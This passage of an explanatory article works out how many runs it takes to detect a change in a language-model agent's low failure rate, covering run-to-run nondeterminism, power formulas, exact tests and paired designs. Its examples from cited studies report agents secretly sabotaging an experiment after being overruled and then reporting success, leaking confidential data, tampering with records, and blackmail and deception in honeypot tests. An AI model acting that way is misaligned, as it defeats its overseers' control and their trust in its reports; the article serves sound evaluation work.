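# How many runs it takes to detect a change in a language-model agent's low failure rate, and what stronger elicitation does to that number

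## Why is a change in a low failure rate hard to see?

A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model take actions, such as running a command or searching a database. The model reads a task, chooses an action, reads the result, and chooses again until it stops. Before people trust an agent with real files or money, evaluators test how often it does something it should not, such as deleting a file it was told to leave alone or claiming to have run tests that it never ran. They give the agent a scenario, which is a fixed task, environment and prompt, and each complete attempt at it is a run. A judge, which may be a program, a person or a second model, marks each run as a failure or not. The failure rate is the probability that a run ends in failure.

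A failure rate of one in ten is far too high for an agent with access to a company's database, but low enough that a handful of runs may well show no failures. Suppose the developer rewrites the prompt or retrains the model, repeats the test and sees fewer failures. Whether this is good evidence that the fix worked depends on the number of runs, and the number needed is usually larger than people expect.

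Evaluators can reduce the number of runs they need through elicitation, which means making the failure more likely with a leading prompt, a high-pressure situation or a more failure-prone model, so that failures happen often enough to count. However, they then measure behaviour under conditions that differ from ordinary use.

### Where the variation comes from

A language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the program draws a token at random according to those probabilities. Lowering a setting called temperature shifts probability toward the highest-scoring tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a four-token example in which the highest-scoring token has a probability of 45% at temperature 2, 64% at temperature 1 and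 87% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the program always takes the highest-scoring token.

A different token may change only the wording of a chatbot's reply, but an agent turns its output into an action, and the result becomes part of its next input, so small differences grow. For example, a few tokens can determine whether a customer-service agent looks up an order or hands the case to a human, which changes the rest of the run. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that, over repeated runs, agents used similar sequences of tools (an average similarity of 0.87) but varied more in the inputs they gave those tools, such as search queries and date formats (0.69). This variation makes misbehaviour harder to study, because a harmless command and a harmful one can differ only in an input, such as the name of the folder to delete.

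Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove the variation between runs, because computers round after each addition. This means (a + b) + c can differ in its last digits from a + (b + c), and the chips that run language models add numbers in an order that depends on how many requests they process together. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, in an analysis quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), name this as the main reason why hosted models vary. As the load on the server changes, so does the batch size, and with it the rounding. The same prompt can therefore produce different outputs without any random sampling.

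The rounding usually doesn't change the text, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it can determine which one the model picks, and the two texts can differ from that point on. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of about 9 percentage points across the combinations. With 32-bit numbers, that variation disappeared.

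The numerical problem has remedies if the evaluator controls the hardware. Thinking Machines Lab has also published GPU routines whose results do not depend on the batch. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that these routines slow matrix multiplication by about 20% and that results still differ between GPU designs. An evaluator who rents a hosted model has much less control and may not even be able to set the temperature to 0. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), setting the temperature in a request to Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error. A user in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message indicating that GPT-5 mini accepts only the default temperature of 1.

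The model is also only one source of variation between runs. Hydari and Iqbal list others: the documents the agent retrieves, the program's rules for retrying a malformed action, live databases, web pages, and the clock. Setting a seed, the number that starts the random draws, does not hold any of these constant.

Perfect repeatability would help less than one might hope. An agent held fixed at every layer either always fails in a given scenario or never does, so one run is enough to find out which. But slightly rewording the prompt or moving the agent to another server may change the result. Evaluators want to know how often the agent will fail for its later users, who won't hold these conditions fixed.

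This applies to safety behaviour as well as exam answers. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four chat models, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, and had a judge label every response as refusal, partial answer or compliance. At temperature 1, the label changed between seeds for 13% to 24% of the requests, depending on the model. At temperature 0, it still changed for 5% to 12%, partly because the judge was inconsistent. Larsen attributes at least nine of one model's 81 label changes at temperature 0 to the judge alone. These were single replies from models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to large agents.

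### Sixty thousand runs of coding agents

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) made the largest measurement on actual agents, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems reported on GitHub. Automated tests decide whether the agent has solved each one. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) and two temperatures, 0 and the one each model's developers recommend. They ran each of the twelve configurations on all 500 tasks ten times, for 60,000 runs in total. Most researchers run the benchmark once and report the score.

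With nothing changed between passes, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. The widest gap, from 60.6% to 66.6%, occurred at temperature 0. None of the six pairs of model and scaffold had a smaller standard deviation at temperature 0 than at the recommended temperature, although ten passes give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Temperature 0 also changed how well the agent performed. One pair solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. An evaluator who chooses temperature 0 to get steadier scores may not get them, and may also be measuring an agent that performs differently.

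Results for individual tasks are more informative than the totals. In five attempts at each task, one of the agents solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once and 15.5% every time, so on about 37% of the tasks it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

Bjarnason and colleagues also measured where two runs of the same task first differ. For one agent, the median was the fifth token at temperature 1 and the 56th at temperature 0, both within the first 1% of the run. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the agent had to add a method to a class in Django, a framework for building websites. The runs were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then the agent wrote about searching for the class in one run and checking the source code in the other. In the first run, it guessed a file path, looked only there, put its patch in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory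 and solved the task.

A gain of 2 or 3 points between single passes may therefore be luck. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, a researcher needs about 9 passes per agent to detect a gain of 2 points and 36 to detect a gain of 1 point. Each pass is 500 runs, so that is about 4,500 and 18,000 runs per agent, respectively.

These agents were failing at programming tasks rather than misbehaving, and they failed often, but the spread in their scores is roughly what chance would produce. If an agent had the same 34% chance of success on each of 500 tasks, chance alone would give its score a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The agents with scores near 34% had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, which is lower because they almost always solve some tasks and almost never solve others. Simple probability is therefore a fair guide to the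 spread, which is much larger with 20 runs than with 500.

### An agent that fails one time in ten

Suppose a hypothetical agent fails in exactly 10% of its runs in some scenario, and each run is independent of the others. Under the binomial distribution, 20 runs will produce two failures on average, and the chance of seeing none is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The standard deviation of the count is √(20 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 1.3, which is large relative to the average of 2.

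| Failures in 20 runs | If the true rate is 10% | If the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 36% |
| 1 | 27% | 38% |
| 2 | 29% | 19% |
| 3 | 19% | 6% |
| 4 or more | 13% | 2% |

So among evaluators who test this same agent, about one in eight will see no failures, and about one in eight will measure a failure rate at least twice the true rate.

The evaluator sees the number of failures but not the true failure rate. Evaluators usually express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range of rates calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated experiments. For two failures in 20 runs, the exact interval is 1% to 32%. For no failures in 20 runs, it is 0% to 17%, so that result does not rule out a true rate of 10%.

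An experiment to test the fix compares two conditions, called arms. The control arm is the agent before the fix, and the treatment arm is the agent after it. If the fix halves the true failure rate from 10% to 5% and each arm gets 20 runs, the treatment arm will show fewer failures in 61% of such experiments. The arms will tie in 21%, and the treatment arm will look worse in 17%.

Evaluators therefore need a rule for when a difference counts. The significance level of a test is the probability that it reports a difference when none exists, and researchers conventionally set it at 5%. A stricter level lowers the test's power, which is the probability that it detects a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. With 20 runs per arm and no failures after the fix, Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts, requires at least five failures before the fix to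 report a significant difference. An agent with a 10% failure rate fails five or more times in 20 runs only 4% of the time, so even if the fix is perfect, the experiment will almost always find no significant difference. A cruder approximate test requires only four failures before the fix, which raises the power to 13%, but researchers commonly plan for 80% power.

The smallest detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a given number of runs will reveal with the desired power. With 20 runs per arm and a starting failure rate of 10%, even a drop to zero is too small. With 100 runs per arm, the rate would have to fall to about 1%. Both results assume a two-sided test at the 5% level, 80% power and a normal approximation. Some agent researchers now publish this figure for their own work. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), an experiment in which models revised their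 own scaffolds, reports a smallest detectable difference of 6.4 to 6.7 points on the benchmark's scale for its 27 independent series of revisions. The experiment could therefore miss a real average gain smaller than that.

A failure rate of 10% can fall by at most 10 points, so any drop is small, and the noise in the measured rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. The standard deviation of the measured rate is 6.7 points with 20 runs and 3.4 points with 80, so halving the noise takes four times as many runs. Evaluators can remove some of the noise by pairing runs, one from each arm, matched on the same scenario and where possible the same seed. Part of the noise is then common to both runs and cancels when they are compared.

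### Estimating, bounding and comparing

People often run together three tasks that call for different evidence.

An evaluator who wants to estimate a failure rate needs a confidence interval narrow enough to be useful, but there is no fixed standard for how narrow that is. Two failures in 20 runs and 20 failures in 200 runs both give a measured rate of 10%, but the interval is about 1% to 32% with 20 runs and about 6% to 15% with 200.

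To show that an agent's failure rate is below a limit, an evaluator needs a result that an agent failing at that limit would rarely produce. This requires no control arm. Suppose the rule for release is a failure rate under 10%. Twenty runs without a failure are too few, because an agent that fails 10% of the time has a 12% chance of producing them. Twenty-nine are enough at the 5% level (one-sided). For a limit of 1%, the evaluator needs 299.

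To show that a rate has changed, an evaluator must compare two sets of runs, and the rate measured in each is noisy. With 20 runs in each set and a true failure rate of 10% in both, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard deviation of 9.5 percentage points, almost as large as the failure rate itself.

Completing one of these tasks does not complete the others. A failure rate may clearly have fallen from 40% to 20% and still be too high for release. Twenty-nine clean runs after a fix support the claim that the rate is now under 10%, but they are not evidence that the fix lowered it, because it may already have been that low. Elicitation changes the rate that an evaluator would want to estimate or bound, so it is mainly useful for comparisons, where the evaluator can apply the same elicitation to both arms.

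## How many runs distinguish a ten per cent failure rate from a lower one?

The number of runs depends mainly on how much lower the second rate is. Suppose an agent fails in 10% of its runs and its developer attempts a fix. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, an evaluator needs about 100 runs of each version if the fix lowers the failure rate to 1%, more than 400 if it lowers the rate to 5%, and more than 3,000 if it lowers the rate only to 8%.

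### Two independent arms

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives a general formula for the number of test questions it takes to tell two language models apart. If each run counts only as a failure or not, and the runs in one arm have nothing to do with the runs in the other, it reduces to the standard formula for comparing two proportions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

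Here n is the number of runs in each arm, and p₁ and p₂ are the true failure rates in the control and treatment arms.

The term in square brackets measures the noise. If a failure scores 1 and any other run scores 0, the score of a single run has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of p(1 − p), and the average of n runs has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Because the arms are independent, the variance of the difference between their measured rates is the sum of the two rates' variances, which equals the bracketed term divided by n. The square root of that variance is the standard deviation of the measured difference, called its standard error.

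The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level. If the fix did nothing, the measured difference would lie within 1.96 standard errors of zero in 95% of experiments, so only a larger difference counts as a change. The 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The measured difference falls short of the true one by more than 0.84 standard errors in 20% of experiments, so for the other 80% to cross the threshold, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 standard errors from zero. Solving for n gives the formula.

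For a fall from 10% to 5%, the bracket is 0.09 + 0.0475 = 0.1375 and the squared difference is 0.0025. Their ratio is 55, and multiplying it by 2.80² gives 432 runs per arm. The standard error is then 1.8 percentage points, so a difference of at least 3.5 points between the measured rates counts as a change.

The next table applies the formula to four possible fixes, using unrounded values in place of 1.96 and 0.84. The last column shows how many failures the evaluator should expect to see.

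| Failure rate after the fix (10% before) | Runs per arm | Runs in total | Expected failures, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 3,211 | 6,422 | 321 and 257 |
| 5% | 432 | 864 | 43 and 22 |
| 2% | 135 | 270 | 14 and 3 |
| 1% | 97 | 194 | 10 and 1 |

Some calculators give slightly different answers, such as 435 instead of 432, because they estimate the noise from the average of the two rates when they set the threshold. The choice of power and test changes the number more. For a fall from 10% to 5%, 90% power raises it from 432 to 578 runs per arm. Using a one-sided test instead lowers it to 341, but that tests only for a fall, so it can't show that a fix has made the agent worse.

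A test with 100 runs per arm has only about 27% power to detect a fall in the failure rate from 10% to 5%. The standard error of the difference is 3.7 points, so the measured rates must differ by about 7.3 points to be significant. The true difference is only 5 points, so a significant result will usually overstate the fall. Doubling the runs to 200 per arm raises the power to 48%.

Miller also rearranges the formula to give the smallest difference that a fixed set of questions can detect, so that researchers can decide whether a test is worth running. In his main example, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions, even though both models answer the same questions and the scores contain no sampling noise. An evaluator comparing failure rates of 10% and 7% in independent arms has neither advantage and needs 1,353 runs per arm.

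### When there are few failures to count

The formula assumes that the measured failure rates follow a normal distribution, which is symmetrical. This is reasonable with 43 and 22 expected failures but poor with ten and one. A count can't go below zero, so when its average is one, its distribution is bunched near zero with a long tail above. Counts are also whole numbers, and one more failure can change the result of the test.

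Another problem is that evaluators have to estimate the noise from the measured failure rate. If a set of runs has no failures, the estimated noise is zero, and the normal 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 0%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to using such intervals for small tests. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, says that averages of many independent draws are approximately normal.) They simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true score. With 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained it 92.5% of the time.

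That figure is an average over true scores spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and a low failure rate is a much harder case. If an agent fails in 1% of its runs and an evaluator runs it 100 times, the normal interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time. In 37% of such experiments the agent never fails, so the interval has zero width.

Miller recommends normal intervals for tests with a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept that these intervals work with thousands. A safety test with 20 or 100 runs of one scenario is well inside the range where the two disagree in practice. For single rates, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval includes every possible true rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, where the standard error is calculated from the possible rate. A possible rate of 5% has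 a standard error above zero even if the evaluator saw no failures, so the interval doesn't shrink to a single point. After n runs without a failure, its upper end is 3.84/(n + 3.84), where 3.84 is 1.96 squared.

For comparing two arms, Fisher's exact test does without the normal curve. It takes the total number of failures as given and calculates how often chance alone would divide them between the arms at least as unevenly as they were divided in the experiment. Suppose there were six failures before the fix and none after it. If the fix did nothing, each failure was about equally likely to occur in either arm, so the probability that all six occurred before the fix is about 1/64. A two-sided test also counts the opposite result, which brings the probability to 1/32, or about 3%. For five failures and none, it is 1/16, or about 6%, which is not significant. (In arms of 24 runs or fewer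 the exact probability is slightly lower, and five failures are just enough.)

Detecting even a perfect fix requires about six failures in the control arm. At a failure rate of 10%, 60 runs produce six failures on average, but the chance of getting at least six is only 56%. Raising that chance to 80% takes 78 runs per arm, whereas the normal-approximation formula gives 71.

If the fix leaves a failure rate of 1%, more than half of all 78-run treatment arms will contain at least one failure. With one failure in the treatment arm, the control arm needs eight for a significant result, and with two it needs ten. Fisher's test then requires 106 runs per arm for 80% power, compared with 97 in the table. For a halving from 10% to 5%, a standard correction to the formula raises the requirement from 432 to about 474. Evaluators can lower these numbers by pairing runs, but they still need a minimum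 number of failures. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) points out that a paired exact test at the 5% level needs six pairs in which only one run fails, with the failure always in the same arm.

### Showing that the rate is below 10%

An evaluator needs only one arm and 29 runs without a failure to exclude a failure rate of 10% with one-sided 95% confidence. An agent that fails 10% of the time has a 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, chance of completing 29 runs without a failure.

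For other limits, the evaluator solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p that of 1 − p is about −p, so the highest failure rate compatible with n clean runs is about 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising the harms of treatments, recommends it for samples of more than 30 patients. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula that also works for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, and the number of clean runs needed to exclude a 10% failure rate rises from 29 to 44.

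*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also warns against concluding that a treatment is harmless because no adverse events were detected, and tells readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. In agent tests, the judge looks for failures, and a run that failed is still a failure if the judge missed it.

An evaluator needs at least 29 runs, all without a failure, to exclude a 10% failure rate. An agent with a true rate of 1% has a 75% chance of passing this test, but one with a true rate of 5% has only a 23% chance. To raise the second agent's chance to about 80%, the evaluator needs roughly 184 runs and a pass mark of no more than 11 failures.

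Evaluators must also choose the number of runs in advance. One failure in 46 planned runs, or two in 61, would exclude a 10% failure rate with the same confidence as none in 29. But an evaluator who restarts the count after every failure will eventually pass almost any agent. An agent that fails 10% of the time takes about 200 runs, on average, to produce 29 clean ones in a row. Sequential tests let evaluators check the results along the way, but under stricter rules.

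One-arm tests need fewer runs than two-arm tests even when the question is about a change, provided the evaluator already knows the old rate. For judges whose verdicts change about 5% of the time when only chance differs between repeats, *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) calculates that detecting an increase to 10% would take 185 items, at the same significance level and power as in the table. Comparing 5% with 10% in two independent arms takes 864 runs, more than four times as many. A known baseline adds no noise, which roughly halves the runs needed in the remaining arm, and the evaluator doesn't have to run the control arm. This saving disappears if the "known" rate is itself an estimate from 20 runs.

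### What 20 runs per model can show

Published tests of misbehaving agents can use far fewer runs than the table would suggest. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models from six developers into simulated workplaces and ran each model 20 times per scenario. An auditor model played the people and systems around the agent, and GPT-5.5 judged the transcripts. The paper reports the results with Wilson intervals.

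In one scenario, the agent works on a fictional project at an AI company, and its manager has overruled its objection to an experiment that would remove part of a model's ability to report on itself. Lynch and colleagues measured how often the agent secretly tampered with the experiment, for example by replacing its data with zeros and then reporting success. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one. The other ten models never did it in a combined 200 runs.

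The Wilson interval for Gemini 3.1 Pro is 34% to 74%, so the behaviour is clearly common for that model in that scenario. For Kimi K2.6 it is 1% to 24%. For each model with no failures it is 0% to 16%, so any one of them could secretly sabotage the experiment in one run out of ten. Pooling the 200 clean runs from these ten models gives a tighter bound on their average rate, which is below about 1.5% by the rule of three. However, one model could still have a rate of nearly 14% if the other nine had a rate of zero.

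Lynch and colleagues write that 20 runs can show that a behaviour recurs but are not enough to rank models. They also warn that a model may have a low rate only because they did not find the version of the scenario that would have elicited the behaviour.

Another of their scenarios illustrates the problem with rankings. The agent discovers that its company is misreporting a safety result, and the judge counts a failure if the agent itself sends confidential information outside the company. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in three of 20 runs, six other models did so once, and six never did. These counts are only weak evidence that Opus 4.7 is the most likely to leak. If all thirteen models had the same failure rate, equal to the overall rate of 9 in 260 runs, at least one would show three or more failures about a third of the time.

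Larger gaps can be inconclusive too. In a scenario about a company founder covering up a suspicious payment, Claude Opus 4.6 tampered with company records in eight of 20 runs and Opus 4.5 in two of 20. If both models had the same underlying rate, Fisher's test puts the probability of a split at least that uneven at 6.5%, just above the usual 5% threshold for significance. Correcting for the number of model pairs a reader might compare would weaken the evidence further.

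Suppose a developer used the same 20-run design to test a fix. If the old version of the agent sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, the new version would have to do so in four or fewer for the drop to be significant.

### Halving a failure rate and nearly eliminating it

Detecting a drop in the failure rate from 10% to 5% takes 432 runs per arm, while detecting a drop to 1% takes only 97. The main reason is that the difference is larger, at 9 points instead of 5. The required number of runs is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so this alone reduces it by a factor of 3.2. Results in the treatment arm also vary less, because almost every run succeeds, and this reduces the number by another factor of 1.4.

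*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports changes of both sizes from attempts to fix the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. The model was tested in three honeypots, scenarios that give a model a chance to misbehave, in this case by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Its average failure rate was 22%.

They first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant declining similar opportunities, which lowered the failure rate only to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with added instructions encouraging the assistant to reason about its values, and removed those instructions before training. Training on the best version of this data lowered the rate to about 3%, and a training set about three times as large lowered it to about 1%.

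The figures below come from applying the formula to those rates, taking the average over three scenarios as a single failure rate and the reported rates as the true ones.

| Comparison | Runs per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 22% against 15% (original model, first dataset) | 480 |
| 22% against 3% (original model, improved dataset) | 44 |
| 22% against 1% (original model, larger improved dataset) | 33 |
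| 3% against 1% (improved dataset, larger version) | 766 |

The second and third rows involve so few failures that the number of runs needed is probably somewhat higher than shown. Even so, testing the improved dataset takes about a tenth as many runs as testing the first one. A developer with only 50 runs per arm would have a good chance of detecting the improved dataset's effect but would probably miss the first one's.

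Progress is hard to measure once a fix mostly works, as the last row shows. Going from 3% to 1% removes two-thirds of the remaining failures, but the difference is only 2 points. Kutasov and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they tested which steps mattered in preparing another dataset, in which the assistant gives users ethical advice. Leaving out the step that rewrites the assistant's responses raised the failure rate from about 1% to 19%, which 40 runs per arm would usually detect. Leaving out the step that rewrites the users' questions raised it from about 1% to 2%, which they describe as within the error bars. Detecting that difference, if it is real, would take 2,316 runs per arm.

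Thirty-three runs per arm are about enough to distinguish a 22% failure rate from a 1% rate. But even if none of the 33 treatment runs fails, the true failure rate could be as high as 9%.

### Choosing the number of runs in advance

Taylor and Bergen planned the sample size for *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) before collecting data. They had 18 models play simple games in which each player chooses between two options. The model chose an option and sent the other player a message, without being instructed to lie. A trial counted as a misrepresentation if the message named the option the model had not chosen.

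They wanted 80% power at the 5% level to detect an effect size of 0.3, measured as Cohen's h. This measure transforms the two rates before subtracting them (h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂), so that differences with the same h are about equally easy to detect anywhere on the scale. An h of 0.3 corresponds to a fall from 50% to 35%, or from 10% to about 3%. Their calculation gave 138 trials per condition, and they ran 144 so that they could use each of 48 orderings of the prompt three times.

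A study of this size can therefore detect a fix that removes about 70% of the failures from a 10% baseline. It has at best an even chance of detecting a halving to 5%. The figure of 138 trials is for a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would have needed 175. Taylor and Bergen used one-sided tests, having registered their predictions in advance. The choice of test affects at least one of their results. For Gemma 3 12B, the effect of changing the order of play was significant at 2.5% in the one-sided test, but its two-sided probability is just above 5%.

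Their design worked well for large effects. When the prompt included a reminder that lying is morally wrong, eight of the 18 models misrepresented their choices significantly less often. GPT-4 Turbo stopped completely, and the reported test statistic matches a fall from 23 misrepresentations in 144 trials to none. That is a fall of about 16 percentage points, which 144 trials can easily detect.

In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) chose a similar sample size, 200 statements per condition, to detect "medium" effects on how models judge whether hotel reviews are genuine. In a two-sided test with independent arms, 200 per condition gives 80% power to detect an h of 0.28, which is a fall from 10% to 3.3%. Detecting an h of 0.2 with the same power takes 393 per condition. That effect is small by the usual convention, but from a starting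 rate of 10% it means that the agent fails about half as often.

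## How much do paired runs save, and what do repeats of one scenario add?

Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 10% to 5% takes 432 runs per arm if the two arms are independent. If the evaluator runs both versions of the agent on the same scenarios and compares the results pair by pair, about 155 pairs are enough in the best case. The saving is usually smaller and depends mostly on how unevenly the failures are spread across scenarios. Repeating each scenario also helps, but it reduces only part of the noise, and counting repeats as separate scenarios overstates the evidence.

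### Only the disagreements count

A pair of runs has four possible outcomes. The table shows how often each should occur when a fix lowers the failure rate from 10% to 5%, under two extreme assumptions.

| Outcome of the pair | If the two runs are independent | If the fix removes half the failures and adds none |
|---|---|---|
| Both runs fail | 0.5% | 5% |
| Only the control run fails | 9.5% | 5% |
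| Only the treatment run fails | 4.5% | 0% |
| Neither run fails | 85.5% | 90% |

Pairs in which both runs fail, or neither does, cancel when the evaluator subtracts one arm's failure rate from the other's. Only the discordant pairs, in which exactly one run fails, carry information about the change. If the runs are independent, 14% of pairs are discordant, and the failure can be in either run. If the fix adds no failures, 5% are discordant, and the failure is always in the run without the fix.

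Quinn McNemar published the standard test for such data in 1947. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the control run fails and c the number in which only the treatment run fails. If the fix does nothing, each of these discordant pairs is equally likely to be of either kind, so b − c has an average of zero and a variance of about b + c. The test statistic is (b − c)² divided by b + c, and a value above 3.84, the square of 1.96, counts as a detected change.

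The number of pairs needed is

n = [1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − d²)]² / d²

where ψ is the share of discordant pairs and d is the difference between the two failure rates. To see where this comes from, score each pair as +1 if only the control run fails, −1 if only the treatment run fails, and 0 otherwise. The average score is d and the average squared score is ψ, so the variance of a score is ψ − d². If the fix does nothing, d is zero and the variance is simply ψ. The 1.96 sets the threshold, so it goes with the noise when there is no change, and the 0.84 goes with the noise when there is one.

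If the runs are independent, ψ is 0.14 and the formula gives about 437 pairs. This is close to the unpaired answer of 432 because pairing independent runs saves nothing. The small difference arises because McNemar's test estimates the noise as if the fix had no effect. If the fix removes half the failures and adds none, ψ is 0.05 and about 155 pairs are enough. Many fixes will fall in between. For example, a fix that prevents 70% of the old failures but causes new ones in 2% of the pairs also lowers the rate to 5%, and detecting it takes about 280 pairs.

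With 155 pairs, the evaluator can expect only about eight discordant ones, so the choice of test matters. Under the exact version of McNemar's test, which compares their split with that of a fair coin, the smallest significant result is six against none. *Consistency Is Not Correction* calculates that an evaluator needs 157 pairs for an 80% chance of getting six discordant ones if the treatment helps in 5% of pairs and never harms. The ordinary test is more lenient. Under it, four against none is significant, although a fair coin produces a split that uneven one time in eight. The mid-p test is a compromise that counts only half the probability of the observed split, and it requires at least five against none.

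*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, compared these tests in simulations with 500 pairs. All of them had false-positive rates within about 1 percentage point of 5%. In experiments designed for 80% power, the ordinary and mid-p tests had a median power of 79%, and the exact test had 76%. But the simulations used success rates of 50% to 90%, which produce dozens of discordant pairs, so they don't show that the ordinary test is safe with only four.

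Like Fisher's test, a paired test can't detect even a perfect fix if the control arm has too few failures. In one comparison in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, a model got four of 60 arithmetic problems wrong. The paper studied methods meant to catch and replace wrong answers. Even a perfect method could have produced only four discordant pairs, for an exact p-value of 12.5%, so the comparison could not have given a significant result. Evaluators can check for this by counting the control arm's failures before they run the treatment arm.

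### Shared difficulty and shared seeds

The advice to analyse language-model evaluations in pairs comes largely from Miller, who adapted it from other sciences along with methods for clustered data. Researchers in language processing had already discussed McNemar's test. Miller splits a model's score on a question into its average score on that question and a random remainder that varies between attempts. If the two models' answers are sampled separately, their remainders are unrelated, so pairing helps only to the extent that the same questions are hard for both models.

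Pairing an agent's runs before and after a fix helps when both versions tend to fail in the same scenarios. If all scenarios have the same failure rate, there is no variation in difficulty for pairing to remove. The same is true if the evaluator uses only one scenario, so pairing 100 runs from before the fix with 100 from after it gains nothing unless the pairs share something else.

Kotawala compared every pair of five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on four question-answering benchmarks, for 40 comparisons in total. The unpaired analysis needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39. This gain is over an unpaired version of Miller's sample-size formula. Kotawala presents it as a gain over Miller's formula itself, but the formula in Miller's paper already assumes a paired analysis.

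The saving from pairing is limited for a rare failure, because two arms with different failure rates can't agree perfectly. For rates of 10% and 5%, the correlation between paired results is at most 0.69, and it reaches that value only if the fix causes no new failures.

Using a shared seed could in principle save more runs. If both versions of the agent use the same random numbers to choose tokens, they will often make the same choice where their probabilities are similar, so they share part of the remaining random variation. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) reports, from theory and experiments on benchmark datasets, that sharing random numbers this way can reduce the number of samples needed to compare models.

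Long agent runs are much harder to couple. Suppose a fix changes the model so slightly that, with ideal coupling, the two versions choose different tokens 1% of the time. The chance that their outputs are still identical is 37% after 100 tokens and under 1% after 500. Once the outputs differ, the two versions have different inputs, and the same random number no longer leads to the same choice. Bjarnason and colleagues found that even repeated runs of an unchanged agent at temperature 0 tend to diverge within the first 1% of a run.

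With a hosted model, a shared seed may not reproduce even a single reply. When *Consistency Is Not Correction* repeated identical requests at temperature 0, the answers differed on one of the 60 arithmetic problems. The study also compared six ways of using extra computation on each answer. Each solved one problem that the baseline had missed, and it was always the problem whose answers had differed between identical requests.

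An evaluator with several repeats per scenario can check whether matching seeds helps by randomly changing which repeats are paired within each scenario. If the share of discordant pairs stays the same, the saving comes only from matching scenarios.

Matching the environment is more practical. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, loaded a fresh copy of the same database before every run. In a check of the set-up, replays on separate copies differed only in the timestamp columns. Starting each run from the same data removes one source of noise, though the agent's choices still vary.

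### A shortcut that gives half the right number

Kotawala also describes an easy mistake in planning a paired test. An evaluator takes the number of runs per arm from a calculator for independent arms and multiplies it by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between paired results. This works if the calculator's formula accounts for the noise in both arms. But the formula (1.96 + 0.84)²/h², where h is the effect size (Cohen's h), accounts for the noise in only one arm, so it gives about half the right number of runs when the two rates are close.

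In Kotawala's example, the two models have accuracies of 65% and 60%, and the correlation ρ is 0.3. The shortcut multiplies 736 by 1 − ρ and gives 515 pairs, but the correct number is 1,028. Kotawala attributes the 736 to a standard textbook and two widely used programs, G\*Power and the pwr package for R. However, 736 is about the number of runs it takes to compare one arm with a known rate, and comparing two independent arms takes about 1,470 in each. Entering these two accuracies into a calculator is a way to check it before using the shortcut, which is safe only if the answer is near 1,470.

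For rare failures, the mistake would leave an evaluation with far too few pairs. For a fall from 10% to 5% with the highest possible correlation, the shortcut gives about 66 pairs instead of 155. With 66 pairs, the exact test has only an 11% chance of detecting the fall. Kotawala shows that the mistake is easy to make but does not claim to have found it in published evaluations.

### What repeats can and cannot reduce

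So far each scenario has contributed one pair. An evaluator who has S scenarios can also run each of them k times in each arm. Let pᵢ be the failure rate of scenario i before the fix and qᵢ its failure rate after it. If the evaluator takes the difference between the measured rates in each scenario and averages these differences, the variance of the result is

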